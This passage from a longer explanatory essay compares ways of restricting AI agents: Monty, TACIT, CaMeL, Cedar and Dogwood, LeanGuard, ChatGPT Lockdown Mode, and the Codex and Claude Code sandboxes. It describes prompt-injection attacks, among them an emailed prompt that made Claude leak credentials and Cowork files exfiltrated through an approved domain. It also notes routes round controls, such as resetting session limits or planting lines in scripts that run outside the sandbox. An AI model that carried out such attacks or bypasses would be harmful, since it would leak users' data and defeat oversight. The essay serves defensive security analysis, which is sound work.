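Pydantic later explained how this was possible. Monty is written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, but programmers can turn off some of its checks in blocks marked "unsafe". One such block in Monty was safe only if a list stayed in memory while the interpreter sorted it, but the garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs, could delete the list before the sort finished. An attacker could then put other data in its place and run code outside Monty's restrictions, much like a native program on a handheld calculator.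 Pydantic fixed the fault and audited the remaining unsafe blocks.

The interpreter had no operation for reading the secret, but an attacker still read it. Monty's interpreter is far larger than a hundred lines, so it has much more room for such faults.

Nobody escaped in the second round, which began at the end of May, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. A third round, offering up to $20,000, ran through August, but Pydantic's product page gives no result for it. In an outside test in May, Simon Willison had an AI coding agent examine Monty. *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) reports that Monty's limits on time, memory and recursion worked as advertised.

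Monty has also matured quickly. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* still described the interpreter as experimental and "not ready for prime time". Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November and labels it stable and ready for production. The company's hosted version is in beta. Monty now runs programs in separate worker processes that start without any of the application's secrets in their environment, so an attacker repeating the April attack would find less to steal. However, a worker on the developer's own computer has no container or virtual machine around it unless the developer adds one.

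All this evidence from testing and code review gives developers good reason to trust Monty more than they could in April, but nobody has proved that escape is impossible.

### What each supplied function adds

Even with a perfect interpreter, someone would still have to check every function the developer supplies. These functions run outside the sandbox with all the capabilities of the developer's application, and the model's program sets their inputs. Pydantic warns that Monty "cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe".

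| What the developer supplies | What the model's program can do | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Calculate, read the clock and get random numbers | The interpreter |
| A lookup in a fixed table | Read any entry in the table | Whether any entry is confidential |
| A read-only folder | Read every file in the folder | The files, and the code that keeps programs inside the folder |
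| A function that fetches any web address | Receive data from any website and send data to it | Everything else the program can read |

For its own contest, Pydantic supplied a simulated file system with an interface so confusing that its designer used it wrongly. Pydantic explained that one participant wrote to the file that was supposed to hold a secret, and others who read the file thought they had won.

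Allowlists help, but a permitted function can still be unsafe. Monty lets a developer share an object with a program and list which of the object's functions the program may call. In an example from Pydantic's documentation, a program can withdraw money from a bank account but can't close it. The withdrawal function subtracts whatever amount it receives from the balance, so a program could overdraw the account, or increase the balance by withdrawing a negative amount. The code is only meant to show how the allowlist works, but a reviewer who checked only the list would miss both problems.

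Functions can also be harmless separately but dangerous together. A program can't leak customer records to an outsider through its functions if they let it read the records or send messages, but not both. If the developer supplies both functions, the program can read a record and send it to a stranger. A filter that searches outgoing messages for customers' names might not help, because the program can scramble the names first.

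The number of combinations grows faster than the number of functions. If any function's output can become the input of any function, including itself, three functions have 9 possible connections and ten have 100, and longer chains add more. A reviewer who approves each new function separately will miss leaks that depend on two of them. The calculator with a written grammar avoids the work of checking combinations only because it has no functions to connect.

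## Languages and policies that a machine can check

The calculator with a written grammar is easy to verify because its language can express only arithmetic. Most agents also need to read files, look up records and send messages. For premise 5 to cover these agents, developers need languages that can express this work and still let a machine check each program or request before it takes effect.

An agent that is allowed to both read a secret and send messages can leak the secret without breaking out of its sandbox. TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a system by Odersky and colleagues, allows both operations but stops secret data from reaching the messages.

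### How TACIT checks a program

The agent doesn't call its tools one by one. It writes short programs in Scala, a general-purpose language, and TACIT handles each program as follows:

1. The agent submits the program in a tool call.
2. The Scala compiler checks it in "safe mode", which leaves out language features that could hide a capability. One of these is reflection, which lets a running program look up and call code by name.
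3. The compiler works out a type for each piece of code. Types usually record what kind of value something is, such as a number or a text. Here they also record which capabilities the code holds.
4. If the code uses a capability that its type doesn't allow, the compiler rejects the whole program and returns an error message. The agent can then correct the program and try again.
5. Otherwise, TACIT runs the program. It can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library, and has to request access to a particular folder, set of commands or set of websites. The access ends with the block of code that requested it, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep it for longer.

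The developer marks some folders as secret. When a program reads a file from one of them, the library returns the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can't open the wrapper, but it can use `map` to apply a function to the contents. The compiler accepts only functions that hold no capabilities, so the function can count words or change capitalization but can't print, save or send anything. The result goes into a new wrapper.

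The compiler accepts this program, which is based on an example from Odersky and colleagues:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val contract = readClassified("/work/secret/contract.txt")
  val size = contract.map(text => text.length)
  println(size)
}
```

The function inside `map` only counts characters. The last line prints the wrapped result, so the user sees the number on their screen while the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

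The compiler rejects this one:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val contract = readClassified("/work/secret/contract.txt")
  contract.map(text => println(text))
}
```

Here the function passed to `map` prints the text, which requires the capability to produce output. Its type is `String ->{io} Unit`, where the braces list the capabilities it holds. But `map` accepts only functions of type `String -> Unit`, which hold none. The compiler finds the mismatch without opening the file and regardless of why the agent wrote the program. In the researchers' experiments, it stopped an agent that tried to print a GitHub key this way.

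The check can also reject harmless programs. In another run, an agent used `map` to write secret text to a file in the secrets folder. The compiler rejected this because the function held a capability to write. The library has a separate operation for saving wrapped text to a secret file.

Many tasks need more than counting characters, so a program can pass wrapped text to a second language model, which the developer runs locally and trusts with secrets. This model might summarise the contract, and its summary comes back in a wrapper. If the contract contains a prompt injection, the summary may be wrong, but the second model has no tools to carry out the injected instructions.

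### The TACIT experiments

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a programming project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords and confidential documents. Each model did 131 trials with the wrapper and the same number without it. In each set, 120 trials paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections. In the other 11, the user directly asked for secrets, sometimes while posing as someone with authority, such as a system administrator.

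| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapper on | Trials without a leak, wrapper off | Ordinary tasks completed, on | Ordinary tasks completed, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 (100%) | 129 (98.5%) | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 (100%) | 120 (91.6%) | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet scored low without it, but Odersky and colleagues suggest this may be an artefact of their set-up, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

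The direct requests were the hardest test, causing 10 of the 13 leaks without the wrapper although they made up only 22 of the 262 trials. Even if a tenth of such requests leaked something with the wrapper on, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no leaks in 22 trials. TACIT's type system is a better reason to trust it than these trials, because it also covers programs that no agent wrote during the tests.

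Researchers have computer-checked proofs for the core of the type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that no one has yet proved that safe mode delivers the properties they rely on. Scala's capability tracking is also experimental, and a compiler bug could let an unsafe program through. Programmers can mark parts of the library as safe without the compiler checking them, and must then verify those parts some other way.

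The researchers used two existing benchmarks to test whether writing Scala makes agents less skilful. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models solved slightly more tasks with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real software faults, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 125 with TACIT and 130 without. The models coped well with the unfamiliar language, and at most 8% of their programs on τ²-bench needed a second attempt. However, the τ²-bench tools return ordinary data, so this comparison doesn't measure how much keeping data in wrappers hinders agents.

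Odersky and colleagues also describe what TACIT does not prevent. A program could leak one bit through a covert channel by taking longer when the secret has a certain property. Scala's checks don't apply to what an external command does, so the developer should allow only specific, safe commands and add a sandbox. An agent can also still give a wrong answer.

### Tracking data with CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that tracks data while a program runs instead of checking the code beforehand. One model plans the task and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source. Before a tool call, the interpreter can check these labels against a policy, for example to stop text from a private file being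 sent to an outsider.

Odersky and colleagues object that CaMeL's form of Python doesn't let the model define its own functions, whereas an agent using TACIT can write most ordinary Scala. They add that CaMeL can't require a piece of code to hold no capabilities, as TACIT's `map` does, and that a value loses its markers once it enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. Suppose an agent summarises a private file for the user, who then asks it to email the summary to a colleague. The model may retype the summary, and the new text has no marker. An agent using TACIT never receives the text of a classified file, so it can't retype that text.

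The last criticism matters most in long conversations, where later requests build on earlier answers. But TACIT and CaMeL did equally well against the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. One attack succeeded against each system in 1,926 trials. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT with two models and compared the results with CaMeL's published figures.

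The attack that succeeded against TACIT planted a recommendation for one hotel in the reviews of another. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the recommended hotel's name appeared in the answer. TACIT's policy allows the user to see public reviews, so no secret leaked.

Neither system was consistently more useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL only 1.4%, but their scores were within nine percentage points of each other in the other three areas. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL did better in all four areas, and completed 81.4% of office tasks to TACIT's 52.9%. Odersky and colleagues call the results comparable, but the gap in office tasks is large. One possible reason for it is that TACIT returned emails, calendar entries and files in wrappers that the agent couldn't read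 inside. This protects the agent from injected text, but also makes it harder for the agent to decide what to do next.

### Cedar and the AgentCore gateway

Another approach lets the agent choose its tool calls freely but checks each one against a written policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed a language called Cedar for such policies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the company's AgentCore service uses Cedar policies. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call that passes through it and refuses any that no policy permits. It also hides from the agent any tool that the policies would always deny.

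A Cedar policy states who is permitted or forbidden to take which action on what, and under which conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. The language has no loops and no operations that change stored data, so an evaluation always finishes, and the order of the policies makes no difference.

These omissions also let a machine answer questions about every possible request. Such questions are undecidable for programs in general, but *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, explains that the designers limited the language so that software could translate policies exactly into logic. An SMT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, can then either find a request with a given property or show that none exists.

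Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to £100 to any customer and up to £500 to gold customers:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when {
  context.amount <= 100 ||
  (principal.tier == "gold" && context.amount <= 500)
};
```

The symbol `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". The customer's tier comes from a login record that the model can't change, while the amount comes from the model's tool call.

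The shop's owner wants to know whether the agent could ever refund more than £500. Let *a* be the amount and *g* mean that the customer has gold status. The solver looks for values that satisfy

a > 500 and (a ≤ 100 or (g and a ≤ 500)).

If *a* is more than 500, it can't be at most 100 or at most 500, so both alternatives in the brackets fail. No request satisfies the formula, which means the policy never allows a refund above £500. Cedar's whole numbers have 64 bits, so there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible amounts, but the solver doesn't have to try them one at a time.

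Now suppose someone types `||` instead of `&&` in the last condition. The formula becomes

a > 500 and (a ≤ 100 or g or a ≤ 500).

A gold customer and a refund of £501 satisfy it, so the solver returns them as a counterexample. The shop's owner learns that the policy is wrong and sees a request it gets wrong.

The correct version of the policy also accepts negative amounts, such as a refund of minus £50, just as the withdrawal function in Pydantic's bank example does. The solver would find such a request immediately if someone asked whether the policy allows negative amounts, but a person has to think of that question.

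Some checks run without anyone having to think of a question. AgentCore automatically looks for policies that allow every request and policies that can never allow one, such as a policy that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. AWS's analysis tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one AWS example, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor then limits the block to orders of more than 200 items. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive, even though it has an extra condition, because it would now allow a discount on 73 limited-edition items.

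AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system that combines Cedar with Rhai, a small scripting language with no built-in access to the computer. The system supplies each operation a script can use, such as reading a log file, and checks each use against a Cedar policy. The design is close to Monty's, but a policy that a solver can analyse replaces some of the checks a developer would write by hand.

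### What AWS has proved about Cedar

An analysis of a policy is reliable only if the policy's translation into logic is correct. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a proof that the translation is correct, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the analysis reports that no request breaks a rule, then none does, and any counterexample it reports is a request that would break the rule.

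The second guarantee took extra work because a solver can produce impossible situations. In one of Torlak's examples, the solver's answer made a category of courses a member of itself. SymCert repairs such answers without changing anything the policy depends on, so the person who wrote the policy gets a request that could really occur.

SymCert took 663 hours of work, including its nearly 22,000 lines of proof. Adding five specific analyses, such as checking whether two sets of policies allow the same requests, then took one working day. On AWS's eight example applications, the median query took less than 60 milliseconds to generate and solve, and the analysis found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

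The proofs don't cover everything that AWS runs. They assume that the solver is correct, and they apply to the Lean version of SymCert, while the production service uses a separate version in Rust. AWS checks the Rust version against the verified Lean version by daily testing with random inputs rather than by proof. It takes the same approach to the part of Cedar that allows or denies requests.

Cedar ignores a policy if evaluating it causes an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). An error in a forbid policy could therefore allow a call that the policy was meant to block. Cedar reduces this risk by checking policies against a description of the tools and their inputs before use.

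Odersky and colleagues consider Cedar policies little more than access lists, because the policies can't require a computation to be free of side effects. A Cedar policy could have limited who received the calendar agent's emails, but could not have detected what the emails revealed.

### Dogwood and rules about earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the shop's policy would allow a hundred refunds of £100 in a row. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules that depend on what an agent has already done. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. Other rules can limit how often an action happens or the total amount spent.

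Dogwood logs tool calls and their results. When a new request arrives, it works out the answer to each question about the past, such as whether there was a matching approval, and adds that answer to the information Cedar uses to decide.

The drawback of rules about the past is that Cedar's automatic analysis doesn't work on them. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A solver analysing a Cedar policy has to cover every possible request, and for Dogwood it would also have to cover every possible history.

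Some analysis should still be possible in principle. An engineer could let the solver choose any answer to the questions about the past, without checking whether a real history could produce it. If the solver then found no way to refund more than £500, that limit would hold for every history. If it did find a way, the result might be a false alarm, because the required history might never occur.

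Rules about past actions can also introduce new mistakes. InfoQ describes a policy that limits transfers to a total of $5,000. If the policy counts only completed transfers, an agent can request three transfers of $2,000 at once, and all $6,000 goes through because none of the transfers has finished when the gateway checks them. Changing one word in the policy makes it count requests instead, which blocks the third transfer.

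Whoever calls the gateway chooses the session ID, and Dogwood checks only the current session's history. A limit of five refunds per session therefore resets whenever the caller opens a new session. If the agent can open sessions itself, it can get around the limit.

A rule can also hold without achieving its purpose. In another example from AWS's documentation, an agent may transfer money only to an account that it has looked up in the past hour. If a prompt injection makes the agent look up the attacker's account first, a transfer to that account satisfies the rule.

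### Proofs about history in LeanGuard

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that proof is still possible when a policy's rules depend on what an agent has already done. LeanGuard checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean. A policy might require an agent to look up an order before changing it, or to change it only once. Software called an adapter supplies the facts for the check, such as who owns the order. LeanGuard never treats text from a tool's output as evidence, so an attacker can't get a call approved by using prompt injection to claim that the customer has agreed. If evidence is missing or malformed, LeanGuard blocks the call.

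The researchers proved that, for every policy and every history, LeanGuard allows a call only if the policy's formal meaning allows it. This proof is about the checker, so it would hold even for a badly chosen policy. Because the policies are also written in Lean, people can prove properties of them too. Sankar and colleagues proved that one of their policies allows a call only if the agent has permission for each of the call's effects and, if the call needs approval, an unused confirmation. Cedar's solver checks such properties automatically, whereas in Lean someone has to construct the proof.

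Five Qwen models were tested on 278 τ²-bench tasks with and without LeanGuard. Without it, they made at least 33 calls that broke the policy and changed something, but with it they made none, as the proof implies if the adapter is accurate. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused calls. When it also explained which rule the agent had broken, success fell to 70.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

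In a separate test, Lean searched for small changes that would make refused calls acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found a change and proved that it worked for 88 of the 252 calls that LeanGuard had refused because of their inputs, usually within a few milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the test doesn't show how much they would help.

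The cost was much higher on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, where the researchers gave agents permission only to read.

| DTap result | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the user's own prompt that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attacks in material the agent read that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Some of the lost usefulness came from medical tasks, where the policy blocked agents from registering patients. Excluding those tasks, the completion rate still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, agents completed about 75% of them with or without the policy, while successful attacks through the prompt fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Withholding a capability barely reduces usefulness when the job doesn't need it, which is also why exam boards can easily ban wireless links.

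In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's answer, for example when it gave a false diagnosis or asked for a customer's passport details. A checker that inspects only tool calls can't prevent such answers.

LeanGuard also stopped 5,792 DTap calls because it couldn't determine what they would do, and almost half of these were general shell commands. This gives some support to premise 6. A policy can always refuse a shell command, but deciding which ones to allow requires knowing their effects.

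### Who writes the specification

Each of these systems checks an agent against a specification, and a person has to make sure that the specification is right.

| System | Trusted part | Who writes the specification |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the programs, and the local model if there is one | The developer who defines the tools and marks folders as secret |
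| CaMeL | The custom interpreter | The developer who writes policies for the tools |
| Cedar in AgentCore | The gateway, the Cedar engine and login records, plus the solver for analysis | The customer's administrator |
| Dogwood in AgentCore | The same gateway and engine, plus the event log and session IDs | The customer's administrator |
| LeanGuard | Lean, the adapter and the records of users' confirmations | The researchers, in the published tests |

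One board can examine a Dutch exam mode for every school in the country, but a policy for an agent usually applies to one company's tools, so each company has to find its own reviewer.

Language models now write some of these specifications. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that an administrator can describe a rule in English and have it translated into Cedar. The service then checks that the result fits the tools and looks for conditions that are impossible or too broad. These checks would not detect a limit of £5,000 where the administrator meant £500, because both are consistent policies. Sankar and colleagues also used a language model to draft their τ²-bench policies, then corrected them by hand. They note that their proofs can't detect errors or omissions introduced in drafting.

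Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested how far this translation can go. They started from 88 written rules for agents that handle medical records, 23 of which another team had turned into working restrictions by hand. One language model wrote Cedar policies, ordinary software checked them for errors and contradictions, and other models judged whether they matched the original rules. The resulting policies covered more of the 88 rules than the hand-written restrictions did. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also used a model to copy some restrictions that were in the other team's code but not in the written rules.

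They then replayed recorded runs of agents through the policies. The policies blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary-task runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making a change. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy their system enforced, but not how much useful work an agent could still do, so the block rate doesn't show whether the agents were careless or the rules were too strict for the job. The researchers warn that developers may switch off protections if the policies are too narrow.

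## AI products that withhold network access

Cedar and LeanGuard check an agent's requests one at a time. Exam mode is cruder because it withholds a few capabilities outright. Several AI products now do something similar, usually by withholding network access.

An AI system can leak secrets if it can access private data, read untrusted text and send data out. Willison (2026) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. An assistant that couldn't read its user's documents or text from strangers would have little to work on.

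### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, for companies, universities and other organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting as intended for a small group with high security needs, such as executives at prominent organisations, and says most people don't need it.

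The company's help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what changes when the setting is on:

- ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages.
- It can't retrieve images from the web, and may not show images in ordinary answers.
- Deep research, which compiles reports from many sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online, stop working.
- Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel.
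- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, although it can still analyse files that users upload.

Lockdown Mode leaves image generation, memory and conversation sharing on. It also does not change whether OpenAI may train models on the conversation.

The change to browsing is meant to stop ChatGPT from leaking a secret in the address of a page it requests. ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages from OpenAI, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives nothing, whatever address the model writes. But search results may be out of date or missing.

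OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic. Ordinary software turns the features off regardless of what the model has read or decided. A model's own resistance to prompt injection, by contrast, is probabilistic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. Extra attempts don't help an attacker whose injected text asks for a tool that has been turned off.

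A deterministic restriction can still have a flaw, and it fails every time someone exploits that flaw. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that the security company Check Point had found a weakness in another feature of the ChatGPT app that let data out despite Lockdown Mode. OpenAI had fixed the weakness on 18 September.

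OpenAI says data could still escape in Lockdown Mode through apps that remain connected, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques. The mode also doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model. An uploaded file or a stored web page can still contain hidden instructions that make ChatGPT's answer wrong.

### Lockdown Mode and exam mode compared

| | Exam mode | Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
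| Whom or what it restrains | The candidate | Injected text that the model might follow |
| What it withholds | Stored files, data transmission and, in some countries, chosen functions | Live web access and other routes out of the conversation |
| What it leaves | The calculator's permitted functions | Uploaded files, memory, stored web pages and image generation |
| Who turns it on | The candidate, usually when an invigilator says so | The user, or an administrator in a managed workspace |
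| How it ends | With a cable, on French models | From a menu, for one chat or altogether, on personal accounts |
| How people can tell it is on | A flashing light that the invigilator can see | A label beside the user's message |

Exam mode mainly keeps help from coming in, whereas Lockdown Mode lets untrusted material in and tries to stop private material from going out. Lockdown Mode therefore aims at only half of the property in premise 1, which is that no outside help enters and no exam content leaves.

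Exam mode and Lockdown Mode also differ in how easily the user can turn them off. A candidate may want to defeat exam mode, so leaving it is meant to be difficult and visible. Someone with a personal ChatGPT account can turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat without anybody else noticing. This makes sense if the setting is there to protect the user, because the design then only needs to stop injected text from turning it off. A managed workspace is closer to an exam room. An administrator assigns members to a role with Lockdown Mode, and a member regains the blocked features only if a workspace owner removes them from that role.

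Lockdown Mode's boundary also varies more than exam mode's. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes to their data when these conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable apps they don't trust, and not to let even a trusted app write data if an attacker might be able to see the result. A read-only app poses less risk of leaking data itself, but it can still retrieve secrets that another feature could leak. An auditor who sees the Lockdown Mode label in a managed workspace therefore knows little about what data can leave until they also read the list of apps.

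Even on a personal account, the label doesn't cover every OpenAI product. It has no effect on network access in Codex, the company's coding agent, which has its own settings.

### Codex without a network connection

Codex needs a command shell, but OpenAI restricts the commands it runs on a user's computer. By default, these commands cannot connect to the network, and they can read files almost anywhere but write only in the project's folder and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and the company's engineers. Codex has to ask before it goes beyond these limits.

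The operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them, so nobody has to work out in advance what the command will do. LeanGuard had to block thousands of calls, many of them shell commands, because it couldn't determine their effects. Codex's sandbox can let such commands run, because a script with unknown effects still can't open a network connection. This is another reason to doubt the strong form of premise 6, since the tool is general-purpose but someone can still check that it can't reach one thing, the network.

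On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which controls the files and network a program can access, and seccomp, which limits the requests a program may make to the kernel. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run a command if macOS can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux and Windows, it also refuses certain policies that the sandbox can't support.

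OpenAI had more trouble on Windows. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, David Wiesen writes that its engineers first tried to block the network without needing an administrator's permission. They changed settings that many programs consult, so that those programs sent their traffic to a dead address, and they put dummy versions of some networking tools where Codex would find them first. This stopped most ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the settings and connect directly, so Wiesen calls the block "only advisory".

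The engineers replaced the first design with a separate Windows account for Codex's commands and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing connections from that account. The firewall also blocks connections from programs that would have ignored the settings changed by the first design. Setting this up requires an administrator's permission. OpenAI still offers a version that doesn't, but warns that its network isolation is weaker.

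Windows already had a sandbox called AppContainer, which gives an app only the capabilities it has declared. Wiesen rejected it because it suits apps whose needs are known in advance, while Codex might use Git, Python, a package manager or any other program the job requires. So premise 5, that developers can restrict AI tools in the same way as calculators, is only partly true here. An exam board can list everything a calculator should be able to do, but OpenAI couldn't do that for a coding agent. It could, however, have the operating system limit file writing and network use for every program.

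Codex can also run on OpenAI's servers, where the work has two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install software and can read any secrets the user has configured. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes the secrets so that the agent can't leak them. It also cuts off the network, unless the user has chosen otherwise.

Codex's "no network access" restriction applies only to the commands it runs. The model runs in the cloud, so whatever Codex reads for the model still goes to OpenAI, whereas a handheld calculator sends nothing to its maker. Codex can also search the web, by default through stored results like those in Lockdown Mode. Connected apps, tool servers and browser tools have separate controls.

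An agent can get around the network restriction later through the files it edits. Codex might add a line to a script that the user runs the next day, outside the sandbox and with the network on. OpenAI warns users to treat such changes as sensitive. By default, it also makes a few folders read-only, including the one that holds Codex's own settings, but someone still has to read the changes made anywhere else.

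The user can also remove the restriction. One option, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", turns off both the sandbox and the requests for approval. Another turns on only network access, and commands can then connect to any public address unless the user writes rules about domains. An auditor therefore has to check the settings on each computer, not just the product's name and version.

### Permission prompts at Anthropic

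Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first relied on user approval as a safeguard. It could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests.

That figure doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of a coding agent's requests may be harmless. But the company also says people paid less attention to each request as requests increased. Experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. An invigilator who had to approve every key press on a calculator would probably also start approving them without checking.

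Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets commands write in the project folder but blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because commands inside the sandbox's boundary no longer needed approval. This drop mostly measures convenience, and whether users are safer depends on the boundary.

Network restrictions also depend on whether users turn the sandbox on. Anthropic's current documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, lists the sandbox as off by default, and on native Windows Claude Code runs commands without one. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so the web tool may still be able to reach a domain that is blocked for shell commands. Codex has a stricter default and applies its sandbox unless the user removes it.

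An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 showed how much restricting network access can matter. A researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked ordinary and most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of Anthropic's 25 trials.

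Defences that look for a conflict between the user's wishes and the agent's actions had nothing to detect, because the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the leak, either by blocking the connection or by denying the agent access to the credentials.

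When Claude Code's sandbox is turned on, its list of allowed domains starts out empty, but commands can still read most of the computer, including files of credentials, unless the user forbids it. If a command tries to reach a domain that isn't on the list, the user's permission settings determine the response. If they call for a prompt, a user who has just pasted in a stranger's instructions must decide whether to allow the connection.

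The same trick might work on a personal ChatGPT account. Lockdown Mode depends on the user wanting its protection, and someone who will paste in a stranger's prompt may also follow a stranger's advice to switch the mode off for that chat. An administrator's lock, or a cable requirement like the one on French calculators, would at least make the mode harder to switch off.

### The approved domain

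Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has a stronger boundary because its users may not be able to judge whether a shell command is safe. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user has shared, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Its network traffic passes through a proxy, which checks each destination against a list of approved domains.

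One approved domain was for Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a shared file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that API to an attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because the domain was approved. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" but the data was still exfiltrated.

The company had thought of its list as a filter on destinations, but it now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain gives an agent every function that anyone can reach there. If a developer allows three domains that each offer 50 functions, the list grants 150 capabilities, though the developer may have wanted only one from each domain. A site may also add functions after the developer has approved it, as remote tools can.

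For example, a developer might allow a code-hosting site such as GitHub so that an agent can download a library, but the site also lets people publish files, which is how the agent in the earlier GitHub attack leaked private ones. OpenAI similarly warns that Codex's domain rules control where traffic goes but don't establish that the destination is trustworthy.

Premise 4, that the check is possible because the interface is small, therefore requires counting functions rather than entries on a list. An exam board can see a calculator's single cable socket and find out what passes through it, but an agent with one approved domain may be connected to a large, changing service run by somebody else.

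Anthropic fixed the fault with a proxy that allows a request to the company's API only if it carries the credential issued to the virtual machine that sent it. Uploads to anyone else's account now fail, although the domain is still on the list. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, requests from Cowork look like requests from any other customer's software.

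Throughout these incidents, the older layers of isolation held, including seccomp, the virtual machine's hypervisor, and gVisor, which sits between a container and the host's kernel. The failure was in the proxy that Anthropic had built itself. Three earlier faults in Claude Code were also in the company's own code, which acted on a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of custom components, because attackers have had years to expose the weaknesses of the standard ones.

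Age may be only part of the explanation. A hypervisor has to keep a program away from everything the user hasn't shared, which is a simple rule to state. The proxy had to allow some uses of an address and refuse others, and its designers hadn't yet worked out which to refuse. The proxy worked as specified, so proving that it matched its specification would not have prevented the leak.

### What an outsider can audit

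Under Premise 3, a third party must be able to check that a capability is absent. For these products, whether this is possible depends largely on whose computer enforces the restriction.

| Restriction | What an outsider can check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | The settings, the published code and how the sandbox treats a test command | How the operating system's own sandbox works, where its maker keeps the code private |
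| Claude Code's sandbox | The settings and the published sandbox code | The same |
| Codex on OpenAI's servers | The network setting | That containers are isolated and that secrets are gone before the agent starts |
| Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers | Whether particular actions succeed | That the container is isolated from other customers and from Anthropic's systems |
| Lockdown Mode | The label and which features stop working | That browsing sends no live requests |

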